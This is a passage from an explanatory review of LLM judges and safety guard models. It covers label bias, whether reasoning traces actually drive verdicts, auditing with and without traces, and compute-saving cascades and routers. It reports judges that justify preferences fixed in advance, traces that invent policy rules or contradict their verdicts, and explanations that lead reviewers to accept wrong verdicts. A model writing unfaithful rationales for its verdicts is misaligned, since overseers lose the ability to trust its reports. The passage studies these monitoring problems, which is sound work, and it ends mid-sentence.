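With only 100 pairs, the smaller shifts are also hard to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o favoured factual answers labelled "human" over those labelled "language model" by 6 points. If exactly six verdicts changed and all moved towards the human label, chance would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time. If seven moved towards it and one moved away, the figure would be 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The papers give only the net shift, so a reader can't tell how many verdicts moved each way.

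Gender labels produced shifts of between −6 and +4 points, which Marioriyad and colleagues treat as no effect. The preference for human authors is somewhat more credible than a single 6-point shift would be, because it has the same direction across judges and is much larger on stories. The 30-point shift from the date label is too large to be chance, regardless of how many verdicts moved the other way.

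The results may also not hold for the models that developers use as judges now, because the judges tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3, date from 2024. In the Qwen3 study, thinking made verdicts more stable when researchers added similar labels, but the researchers didn't count how often the traces mentioned those labels.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested how judges explain a choice between almost equivalent candidates. One model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, and five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared them. The judges could call a tie, but with the basic prompt, which again puts the verdict before the explanation, they almost never did. They picked a winner and explained in a few sentences why it was better. When the prompt named four criteria, such as accuracy and fluency, the same judges called a tie in roughly 71% to 84%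 of cases. Under the basic prompt, the judges were evidently justifying preferences that a small change in the prompt's wording could remove.

The paper's measure of how much the explanations changed is less convincing. When misleading labels were present but the verdict stayed the same, the average distance between the old and new explanations was about 0.75 to 0.81. On the paper's scale, two explanations with unrelated meanings would be 0.5 apart, and higher values would indicate opposing meanings. That is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts, so either the reported distances or the formula is probably wrong.

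### Was the verdict fixed before the trace?

The label studies are about what an explanation leaves out. Na ran two tests on a guard model that reasons before its verdict, to see whether the trace influences the verdict at all.

In the first test, the guard wrote several new traces for each item, and the majority verdict differed from the original on 5.08% of items. In the second, Na recorded the guard's activations at an early, a middle and a late point in the trace. A linear probe trained to recognise harmful items from the late activations gave an average confidence of about 0.67 on both the early and the late activations. Na concludes that the guard decides first and uses the trace to justify its decision.

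To find out what a reasoning trace contributes to a verdict, a researcher has to compare the reasoned verdict with the one the same judge gives without a trace. Resampling the trace to see whether the verdict changes isn't enough, because it only compares reasoned verdicts with one another. Suppose a judge accepts 17 × 24 = 418 when it answers at once, but works out 408 and rejects the claim whenever it reasons. Ten resampled traces would lead to ten identical verdicts, which would suggest that the trace makes no difference, although it reversed the verdict each time.

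Na's argument needs that second comparison. It assumes that the guard forms a first impression of each item and that its final verdict differs from this impression with a probability of at most ε. It then uses the 5.08% from resampling as a measure of ε. Even if that were the right number, the trace could still correct a good share of the guard's mistakes:

share of wrong first impressions corrected ≤ ε / share of first impressions that are wrong

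If 15% of first impressions are wrong and 5% of verdicts change after the trace, the trace could correct up to a third of the errors. Na treats 5% as the maximum chance that the trace corrects any given error, but that would follow only if the trace were no more likely to change wrong impressions than right ones.

The probe result also has problems. The early point is already inside the trace, so the guard may have written something that indicates its verdict by then. The average confidence can also stay at 0.67 while confidence on individual items rises and falls. If the average includes harmless items, it may mostly reflect the share of harmful items. If it covers only harmful ones, 0.67 is oddly low for a guard whose verdicts are nearly always close to certain. That would mean the probe picks up only part of what determines the verdict.

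### What a probe can and can't show

A probe can find information in a judge's activations that the judge may not use for its verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a collection of pairs in which the answer that looks better is worse. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. A probe trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time.

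Part of that success came from answer length, since choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this collection. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a control trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore held information about which answer was better, even though the verdicts often favored the worse one.

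A probe can also miss information that already affects the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 judges as they ran. The edits first changed the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, but a simple reading of the activations didn't match the final verdict until about 91%. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, edits changed the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where the reading first matched it.

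They distinguish three findings: that a researcher can read a preference from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the preference to reach its verdict. Their experiments establish the first two but not the third. They studied activations at the point where the judge gives its verdict, not within a written trace. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly treats a probe's success as evidence only about timing unless it is backed by an experiment that changes the activations. Its position is otherwise close to Na's, since it argues that much of a model's reasoning takes place in its activations before it appears in words.

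In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes on the activations after the first few tokens of a trace. The probes predicted well whether the final answer would be correct, even for questions on which the model needed a much longer trace to reach an answer. This doesn't show that the rest of the trace was unnecessary, because an outcome can be predictable before the work that produces it is finished.

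### When the verdict changes during the trace

The strongest evidence against Na's conclusion comes from Chegini and colleagues, who forced a verdict after every token of the trace. For one safe prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%, so the reasoning changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. Reasoning also raised the accuracy of most judges in the study, so for those judges it must have corrected more verdicts than it made wrong.

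Chegini and colleagues found rising curves in several models, including a guard they had trained on GuardReasoner's examples. Na's guard learned from the same examples, so the training data alone can't explain why one study found movement and the other found none. The two results are compatible, though, because a guard could settle most items at once and still reason its way into many of its mistakes. Chegini's curves average only over false alarms, which made up about 15% of the safe items for the trained guard, so they don't show what happened on the items it judged correctly.

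The studies also used different measures and model sizes. Chegini and colleagues recorded the verdict the model would have given at each point, which addresses the question more directly than a probe's confidence does. Their guard had 8 billion parameters, while the GuardReasoner model in Na's resampling test had about 1 billion.

### Traces written to fit a known label

GuardReasoner learned from traces written to support known labels, so it may be an unusually favourable case for the view that traces only justify a verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* describes this as a common way to train guards, in which the developer shows a teacher model the prompt and the correct label and asks it to justify the label.

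Training on such traces encourages a guard to settle on a label early. The first sentence of a justification often reveals which label it supports, so to imitate that sentence the guard has to predict the label before it writes anything. The rest of the trace then trains it to justify that prediction. Few of these traces start out leaning towards one label and end with the other.

Reinforcement learning creates a different incentive. The judges in *J1*, for example, received a reward for the right verdict whatever their traces contained. A trace that helped the judge find a mistake would therefore lead to more reward than one that only justified its first guess. The traces may still be incomplete, but the different incentive makes it risky to apply a result from GuardReasoner to such judges.

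The dual-hypothesis guard avoids part of the problem. The model that writes its training traces receives only the prompt, and makes the best case for "safe" and the best case for "unsafe" before comparing them. Training uses the correct label only later, to reward the guard when its comparison agrees with that label. The guard also lists the words in the prompt that made it choose "unsafe", so researchers can remove those words and see whether the verdict changes.

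### Changing the reasoning and watching the verdict

If a researcher replaces a judge's reasoning but keeps its prompt the same, any change in the verdict must come from the reasoning. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) reports such an experiment with a judge that reasons in a compressed sequence of internal states instead of text. The researchers changed one criterion in the judge's instructions to favour a chosen answer and let the judge reason with it. They then gave the judge this reasoning with the original instructions.

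Over 398 pairs, the replaced reasoning raised the log-odds of the chosen answer by 2.75 on average. If a judge were evenly split between two answers, that would raise the probability of the chosen one from 50% to 94%. The opening of the reasoning had little effect, but the effect grew as the researchers supplied more of it. When the judge also saw the new criterion in its instructions, the log-odds rose by 4.58, equivalent to going from 50% to 99%. The reasoning alone accounted for about 60% of this full effect, measured in log-odds.

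This is good evidence that a criterion can affect the verdict through the judge's reasoning, and the slow start doesn't fit the idea that the verdict is fixed at the beginning. But the sequence isn't readable text, and the judge was specially trained to reason this way. Repeating the experiment with written traces would show whether the words have a comparable effect.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* describes a related test on a guard that reasons internally. For each item, the researchers replaced the guard's internal reasoning with its reasoning from another item that it had classified correctly. When both items had the same correct label, the guard's confidence in that label rose on average, so the internal reasoning evidently influences the verdict. But the reasons one request is unsafe seldom apply to another,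 so the guard was probably using a general signal for the label. A trace reconstructed from such internal reasoning could therefore give specific reasons that had little effect on the verdict.

### What the text of a trace does show

Sometimes a trace contradicts its verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards whose reasoning identifies a harm in a text they then label "safe", and guards whose reasoning supports allowing a text they then label "unsafe". Both errors occurred in a guard trained in the ordinary way on reasoning traces, and they became less common after training that tied the label more closely to the reasoning. A reader can see such a contradiction and know that the reasoning, the label or both are wrong.

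Agreement between the trace and the verdict is weaker evidence, because a guard that picks its verdict first and then generates a justification will also produce a matching trace. Closer agreement also doesn't always come with more accurate verdicts. In one comparison in *ConsisGuard*, a guard trained with a standard preference method had a higher average consistency score than the paper's own guard (9.65 against 9.36) but a slightly lower F1 on harmful prompts (80.7 against 81.6).

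A reader can still learn a good deal from a trace without knowing whether it decided the verdict. The trace shows which criteria the judge wrote down, so if a judge criticises a one-word answer for lacking background that nobody asked for, the developer can see that the instructions need to be clearer. It also shows which facts the judge stated about the candidate, and the reader can check them against the candidate. For example, GPT-4's explanation of its verdict on the bond question revealed a factual error even though the verdict was right.

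Omissions are harder to interpret. If a judge lists the facts that a clinical note should contain and leaves out the patient's allergy, the reader can check the note for it. But the reader can't tell whether the judge overlooked the allergy, because information missing from the trace can still affect the verdict.

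## What can an auditor check, with and without a trace?

An auditor may be the operator's own reviewer, an outside researcher or a regulator. With only a guard's labels and scores, the auditor can measure how often the guard is wrong by testing it on labelled examples, but can't find out why it flagged a particular text. A trace or rationale adds claims that the auditor can compare with the text and the policy, but the error rates still have to come from the test.

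### One disputed verdict, two records

Members of a hypothetical gaming forum post answers they got from a chatbot. Rule C2 of the forum's policy forbids instructions for cheating in online games, and rule C3 allows explanations of how games detect cheating. A member posts a chatbot's explanation of how detection software recognises players whose aim is too steady. The forum's guard removes the post, and the member complains.

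If the guard is a direct classifier, the log contains the post, the classifier's version, a score of 0.83 and the threshold of 0.80. A test report gives the classifier's false-positive rate as 2%. If the guard is a reasoning judge, the log contains the post, the judge's version, the policy, the label "violates C2" and a trace. According to the trace, the policy forbids anything that helps players avoid detection.

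| Auditor's question | Direct classifier | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a close call? | Yes, 0.03 above the threshold | Hard to tell, because the label's probability is usually near 1 after a trace |
| Which rule did the post supposedly break? | Unknown, unless the classifier scores each rule separately | C2 |
| Did the guard misread the policy? | Can't tell, because it has no written policy to read | Apparently, because the policy has no rule about avoiding detection |
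| How often does the guard remove acceptable posts? | 2% of them | Unknown without a similar test |
| Would another author's post have stayed up? | Change the name and run it again | Change the name and run it again |
| Is the verdict right? | A person has to compare the post with the policy | A person has to compare the post with the policy |

With the trace, the auditor can find a likely mistake within minutes. The forum can then add a sentence to the policy, run the judge again and see whether the verdict changes. But the invented rule may not have decided the verdict. A trace without errors can also omit an improper influence, such as the date labels that Marioriyad and colleagues used.

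With the direct classifier, the auditor can find the same weakness by counting. Suppose the auditor collects 200 acceptable posts about cheat detection and the classifier flags 60 of them. The false-positive rate on this subject is then 30%, 15 times the overall rate. This shows that the problem affects many members, which a single trace couldn't show. But the remedy is slower, because the forum has to label more posts of this kind and retrain the classifier.

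With or without a trace, the record needs to include the judge's complete input. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that systems wrote from retrieved passages, with errors marked by human annotators. One answer contradicted its source, but the judge flagged it only when the researchers also provided the three source passages. Without a log of the input, an auditor can't tell a poor judge from one that lacked the necessary information.

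The operator of a reasoning judge also has to save the trace when it is written, because a judge that picks its words partly at random may write a different argument if it is run again. A direct classifier will give almost exactly the same score on a second run, as long as the operator has kept the old version of the classifier.

Reasons can also reveal errors behind correct verdicts. For *Solver to System* (2026), an expert read 20 justifications from cases in which a model had correctly rejected a faulty program for solving differential equations. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten of them, and all ten would count as successes in a test of verdicts alone. The expert found an incorrect claim in four of the ten, and a judge model did so in six.

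### A guard that reads the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight guard models, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters, that take a written policy and a text as input. An ordinary safety classifier learns its policy only indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can add a rule by editing the prompt.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the guard puts its trace in a reasoning channel and its verdict in an output channel. The developer chooses what the verdict contains, from a single 0 or 1 to a label with the numbers of the broken rules, a stated confidence and a short rationale. In the guide's example, the output includes the rule number, H2.f, and a note that the content compares a protected group to animals.

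The guide recommends asking for the decision before the justification. The log then contains both a trace and a rationale. The guide also claims that requiring a rationale makes the model reason more carefully, but gives no figures for this.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the guards with the models they came from, with GPT-5 and with Safety Reasoner, a similar guard that OpenAI uses internally.

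| Model | Right under every policy (%) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The first column understates the model's accuracy on a single policy, because the model received several policies at once and OpenAI counted a text as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under all of them. The report doesn't give the number of policies. If there were five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, and with ten it would mean about 93%. The extra training raised scores over the original models by 12 to 14 points on this test and by 3 to 4 on the two public sets.

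All three columns measure labels. OpenAI doesn't report how often the guard cites the right rule or describes the policy correctly, which is what an auditor would most need to know about the traces.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the guard, which also takes a lot of time and compute. For some of its own launches, OpenAI has spent up to 16% of total compute on safety reasoning. It recommends the guard for harms that are new or changing, for subtle subjects, for risks with too few labelled examples, and for services where explanations matter more than speed.

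The report also warns that the traces can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy in the prompt. The forum's judge made this kind of mistake. OpenAI put no direct pressure on the traces during training, partly because it wants developers to be able to see how the model reasons. A model rewarded for acceptable-looking traces might learn to write them regardless of how it reached its verdict. But without that pressure, nothing in the training directly discourages the model from inventing a rule.

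Software can catch some of these inventions by checking that each cited rule number exists and that each quotation appears in the policy. Checking whether a paraphrase is fair is hard to automate, so a person still has to compare the trace with the policy.

### Recording the evidence before the score

A developer can also make the judge write down its evidence before it scores anything. Tapwal and colleagues tested this in their comparisons of paraphrased summaries, showing each judge 1,000 pairs under five conditions:

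- no labels
- "true" labels, attributing the first summary to a language model and the second to an older program that extracts sentences
- the same labels swapped
- placebo labels, which look credible but contain no information
- swapped labels, followed by a correction after the verdict

A language model had written both paraphrases, so even the "true" labels were partly false.

Besides the basic prompt and the one that named four criteria, they tested a third, called Proof-Before-Preference. It asked the judge to first write notes on each criterion, supported by exact quotations and without a verdict. Using only these notes, which it was not allowed to change, the judge then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, added up the scores and justified the result in one sentence.

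The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary, called a tie or chose the second.

| Condition | Basic prompt | Criteria named | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 540 / 0 / 460 | 97 / 840 / 63 | 34 / 937 / 29 |
| "True" labels | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 680 / 215 / 105 | 39 / 925 / 36 |
| Swapped labels | 800 / 0 / 200 | 683 / 210 / 107 | 39 / 923 / 38 |
| Placebo labels | 960 / 0 / 40 | 540 / 240 / 220 | 39 / 928 / 33 |

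A tie is usually the right answer here, since two people who each checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Naming the criteria produced ties, but most of these disappeared when labels were present. When evidence came first, the labels made almost no difference, and the other four judges showed the same pattern.

The labels' effect on the other judgements is less clear. Gemma mostly chose the first summary whichever way round the labels were, as did the other four judges with the basic prompt. If Gemma had favoured the summary with the language-model label, swapping the labels should have reversed its choices. Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the judges don't seem to have chosen summaries according to their labels.

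When told the true labels, judges with the basic prompt changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, compared with 5% to 22% for judges with the evidence-first prompt. Mistral-7B changed 76% of its verdicts even though it had chosen the first summary in all 1,000 pairs under both the true and the swapped labels. It therefore can't have been returning to the verdicts it gave under the true labels. Perhaps it treated the correction as a sign that its answer was wrong.

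Tapwal and colleagues also measured how often an explanation's wording leaned towards the label when the verdict stayed the same. The highest share was about 43%, for Mistral-7B. Their formula would give 50% if the wording were unrelated to the labels, so this is poor evidence that explanations adapted to the labels.

The experiment's main weakness is that it rewards ties. A useless judge that called every pair a tie would look perfectly resistant to labels. Tapwal and colleagues also compared summaries of clearly different quality, and the judges nearly always chose the better one, but the paper doesn't specify whether those judges used the evidence-first prompt. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only summaries, gave no confidence intervals and didn't measure the added cost.

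The protocol is useful to an auditor even if it makes verdicts no more accurate. The auditor can confirm the quotations with a text search and add up the scores to check that they lead to the verdict. The auditor still can't tell why the judge chose those quotations, and the published prompt lets the judge see the labels while choosing the quotations.

### Explanations written on request

Some guards reason internally and write an explanation only on request. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* introduced one, LR-Guard, in October 2026. LR-Guard adds 32 special tokens to the end of each prompt. Eight are for the case that the prompt is safe, eight for the case that it is unsafe, and sixteen for comparing the two. The model processes all 32 in one pass, then writes a label and lists the words that make the prompt unsafe.

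To produce an explanation, a separately trained adapter (a small set of additional weights) uses the stored results of that pass to write out the two cases and the comparison. When the guard handled one prompt at a time, it took 0.5 seconds to produce a label and 2.8 seconds to produce a label with an explanation. The teacher model, which writes its reasoning first, took 9.8 seconds.

The speed doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. After training on ToxicChat examples, LR-Guard reached an F1 of 83.7 on that dataset, compared with about 80 for gpt-oss-safeguard, which was given only a policy. The two tests may not be identical, but the gap fits OpenAI's remark that classifiers trained on plenty of labelled examples can do better.

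The adapter writes the explanation after the verdict, and the guard never uses it. The explanation could still accurately report the internal reasoning behind the verdict, but training teaches the adapter to reproduce the teacher's reasoning about the same prompt instead.

One annotator compared 100 of these explanations with the teacher's originals. All three parts kept the teacher's meaning in 72 cases. In 85 cases, the explanation's comparison reached the same conclusion as LR-Guard's label. In the other 15, an auditor would get no argument for the label. The training method may be partly responsible, because when the teacher was wrong, the researchers stopped training the guard to imitate the teacher's label and comparison but apparently still trained the adapter to reproduce the teacher's text.

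The experiment that swapped the guard's internal reasoning between prompts doesn't settle whether the explanation is connected to the label. Reasoning from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered the guard's confidence in the correct label, but the researchers measured only the label. The adapter also has access to the prompt, so it might write a plausible argument without using the internal reasoning. A swap that changed the label and the explanation in the same direction would be much better evidence of a connection.

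Until someone runs that test, an auditor should treat the explanation as a suggestion about what to check. The guard's list of unsafe words is more useful for this, because the auditor can test it by deleting the words. To request an explanation months later, the auditor needs the original prompt and the same version of the guard, so the operator has to keep both.

### Do reasons help people catch a wrong verdict?

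A convincing rationale may lead a reviewer to accept a verdict they would otherwise have rejected. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with a judge that searches the web and decides whether sentences written by Gemini are accurate. They concentrated on 280 sentences for which the judge had low confidence. On these, the judge was right about 60% of the time, and people without help were right 69.3% of the time.

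Different groups of people saw different parts of the judge's output. Search results with quotations from the sources raised accuracy to 73.3%. When the judge was right, people who saw this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% for people without it. When the judge was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% against 61.5%).

Adding the judge's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 85% when the judge was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than they would have alone, so the full output gave no significant overall benefit. Showing two opposing arguments avoided this harm but didn't help.

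Evidence also helped less as people gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with the judge's confidence lowered accuracy.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions where the model was unsure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. They gained 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant, when it was wrong. People mostly benefited by accepting good suggestions, which does little to help an auditor find errors.

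Older studies had similar results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect predictions. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people relied too much on ChatGPT's explanations when checking factual claims.

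But explanations helped a great deal in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With only the AI's answer, people corrected 27.5% of its mistakes and accepted 62.5% of its correct answers. With an explanation from a language model, they corrected 47.5% and accepted 89.2%, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people with explanations did better than the AI alone.

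The type of task probably explains much of the difference. Everything needed to check an LSAT argument is on the page, so an explanation can expose a faulty step. A false claim about the world may seem fine until the reader looks up the facts. Reviewing a moderation verdict resembles the LSAT task when the reviewer has the text and the policy, but none of these studies tested that.

An operator can show reviewers the quoted passages and the relevant rule, and reveal the judge's verdict only after they have made their own decision. Jain and colleagues cite research in which deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance on it.

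### When the law requires reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services that remove a user's post to give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" (Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU). The same duty applies when they demote a post, stop payments or suspend an account. Some cases are exempt, such as deceptive commercial content in high volumes.

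The statement must give "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision" and disclose any use of automated means. It must also name the law or term of service that the content supposedly breaks, explain why, and tell the user how to contest the decision.

Article 17 doesn't require a reasoning trace. If the gaming forum used a direct classifier, an employee could read the post and write the explanation. A reasoning judge could draft it, but the forum would risk sending the member an explanation that cites a rule that doesn't exist. A rationale can also argue well that a post breaks a rule without reporting the facts the judge relied on, and Article 17 requires both the argument and those facts.

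Two other articles require things that no trace can supply. Under Article 15, all but the smallest providers must publish a report at least once a year that includes indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Measuring these requires a test on labelled examples. Under Article 20, larger online platforms must let users complain for at least six months after a decision, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome rather than leave it to automation alone. If the forum falls under this article and its staff see that rule C3 allows the post, they must reverse the removal.

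Article 17 concerns information that a user provides. It covers a chatbot's answer that a member posts on a forum, but it doesn't obviously cover a chatbot's own guard blocking an answer before the user sees it.

Online platforms also have to send their statements of reasons to a public database. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database is meant to allow more scrutiny of moderation decisions, but it doesn't contain the moderated content. An outside researcher can count how often a platform cites a rule or uses automation, but needs separate access to the posts to check whether the reasons are true.

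## How can direct and reasoned verdicts be combined?

A developer can reserve reasoned verdicts for some items or get both kinds of verdict on every item. Suppose a direct verdict takes 1 unit of compute and a reasoned verdict takes 20.

| Arrangement | What happens | Average cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The direct judge scores everything and passes 5.5% of items on to the reasoning judge | 1 + 0.055 × 20 = 2.1 |
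| Learned router | A small model sends 5.5% of items to the reasoning judge and the rest to the direct judge | 0.945 × 1 + 0.055 × 20 = 2.0 |
| Averaging | Both judges score everything | 1 + 20 = 21 |

The cascade and the router both save about 90% of the compute needed to reason about every case, though the router's figure leaves out the small amount needed to run the router itself. Averaging saves no compute, so it is only worthwhile if it improves the verdicts.

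### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a guard cascade, the direct judge scores each response first. If the score is below a threshold, the response goes to the user without going to the reasoning judge. If it is above the threshold, the reasoning judge gives a second verdict, and the system blocks the response only if that verdict is also "unsafe".

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 responses, 100 are unsafe. The direct judge flags 5,500 responses (5.5%), of which 98 are unsafe and 5,402 are acceptable. The reasoning judge confirms 90% of the 98, so the cascade catches 88 unsafe responses, a recall of about 88%. Even a perfect reasoning judge couldn't raise recall above 98%, because the cascade can't recover the two unsafe responses that the direct judge missed.

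The false-positive rate falls in the same way. The second judge can wrongly flag up to 18% of the acceptable responses it sees while the overall rate stays below 1%. Reasoning guards may therefore work well as the second judge, since their near-certain scores make a 1% limit hard to meet when they judge every response. But the acceptable responses that reach the second judge are the ones the first judge flagged, so it will probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic.

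The example also assumes a very good first judge. Without reasoning, the safety guard that Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned caught 40.0% of unsafe items at a 1% false-positive rate. A cascade that began with this guard at that threshold could catch at most 40.0% on the same tests. A looser threshold would raise this limit but also send more items to the second judge.

The developer is unlikely to find the unsafe responses that the first judge misses by sampling ordinary traffic. In the example, only two of the 94,500 responses that pass the first judge are unsafe, and a reviewer who checked 1,000 at random would almost certainly find neither. The developer therefore has to measure the first judge's recall on a labelled collection of unsafe responses.

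The cost ratio of 20 is only an assumption, and batching can change it greatly. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports on a guard that returned only "safe" or "unsafe". It was 133 times as fast as its reasoning teacher when each handled one prompt at a time, but 23 times as fast in batches of 50.

### Passing on doubtful items

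A cascade can also pass on the items about which the first judge is unsure, whichever label it prefers. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) defines confidence as the higher of the two label probabilities. If it is at least 0.70, the first verdict stands, and otherwise a larger model decides. An item that goes to the larger model takes

time = first model + transfer + second model

The first model runs on an ordinary processor and takes 38.9 ms on average, while the second runs on a specialised chip and takes 21.8 ms. This cascade reduces the load on the chip, but it can be faster than sending every item straight to the second model only if the transfer to the chip takes more than about 17 ms.

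The range of scores that counts as doubtful has to suit the threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a system that passes on items whose scores lie within a set margin of the threshold. For toxic text, the best threshold was 0.15. Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 extended the doubtful range from 0.10–0.20 to 0–0.30, which included most of the items, and the delay rose from 58.6 to 74.5 ms. On four other collections, where thresholds near 0.5 worked well, the choice of margin hardly changed F1.

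### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described two cascades that check conversations with a chatbot. In the first, a small classifier screens everything and passes about 10% on to a larger classifier that uses three times as much compute. On average, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. The system needed 5.4 times less compute than an earlier single classifier that checked everything. A newer, more efficient version of the large classifier accounts for a factor of 3 of this reduction, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.

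Since most of the cost was in the first stage, the second cascade replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the chatbot's own activations and costs almost nothing. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. A classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then scores those exchanges, and the system combines the logits of the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

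If the probe gives a logit of 2 (a probability of 0.88) and the classifier gives −3 (0.05), the combined logit is −0.25 (0.44). Combining them helps because the probe's scores correlate less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores do with each other, so one can offset some of the other's errors.

This cascade needs over 40 times less compute than the single classifier. The single classifier needs 50% more compute than the system before it, so the cascade needs about 29 times less than that older system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the cascade adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the chatbot, down from 23.7%.

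During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's original classifiers. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges that the probe sent on for further checking were flagged. The first cascade had a lower flag rate, 0.036%, so the system that used the least compute wasn't the one that flagged least. Flag rates include justified flags and don't measure recall.

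Cunningham and colleagues' second stage is a larger classifier, and they don't describe it as reasoning before its verdict. OpenAI uses a reasoning judge, Safety Reasoner, as the second stage for subjects such as biology and self-harm, where it reviews the relevant content that small classifiers pick out. Recognising that a text is about biology is easier than recognising that it is dangerous, so the small classifiers should miss few dangerous texts. However, harmless biology questions also go to Safety Reasoner, which uses more compute than the classifiers.

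### A router that chooses before judging

A cascade needs a first verdict before it can pass an item on, whereas a router predicts from the item itself whether reasoning will be worth the extra computation. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) suggests that routing could improve accuracy, because quick and slow judgements corrected different mistakes and a perfect choice between them would have been far more accurate than existing ways of combining them.

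Zhang and colleagues built such a router, called RACER, for judges that compare two answers. To train it, they ran the same judge with and without reasoning on about 40,000 pairs, and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router receives a list of numbers that represents the question and both answers, and returns a probability of using reasoning. Its basic objective is

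maximise: average accuracy

subject to: average cost ≤ C

where a direct verdict costs 1 and C is the budget. The training procedure puts a price, λ, on each unit of cost and maximises accuracy minus λ times cost. Suppose λ is 0.05 and reasoning costs 4 extra units, so it has to raise the chance of a right verdict by at least 0.20. An item on which it raises that chance from 60% to 90% qualifies, and one on which it raises it from 90% to 95% does not. A higher λ makes the router use less reasoning, so training adjusts λ until the average cost fits the budget.

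A router that meets its token budget in training may miss it on new data, because the length of reasoned verdicts relative to direct ones varies between datasets. On WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts and responses, a reasoned verdict took 3.4 times as many tokens as a direct one, so a budget that averages twice the tokens of a direct verdict allows reasoning on 42% of items. On OffsetBias, the ratio was 4.7, and reasoning on 42% of items would use 2.5 times the tokens of direct verdicts, which exceeds the budget. On Magpie Ultra, the ratio was 11.2, so a router trained there could use reasoning on only 10% of items. The same share on OffsetBias would use 1.4 times the tokens of direct verdicts and leave much of the budget unused.

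RACER therefore plans for less favourable data. It considers all the ways of reweighting the training items that stay within a set distance of the original weights. It then maximises accuracy under the worst reweighting for accuracy, and keeps the cost within budget under the worst reweighting for cost. In practice, the weights are approximately

accuracy weight ∝ e^((mean accuracy − item's accuracy) / τ)

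cost weight ∝ e^((item's cost − mean cost) / τ)

The first line gives more weight to items the router gets wrong, and the second gives more weight to expensive items. If half the items cost 1 and half cost 5, the ordinary average is 3. With τ = 4, the weighted average is 3.9, and the router has to keep this higher average within the budget. A smaller τ makes the router more cautious.

On new items from the training collections, RACER matched the accuracy of reasoning about every item at roughly half the cost, and often exceeded that accuracy. It can do better because some direct verdicts are right where the reasoned ones are wrong. The next table compares RACER with three earlier routers at a budget of 4, with results averaged over RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, with the average cost in parentheses.

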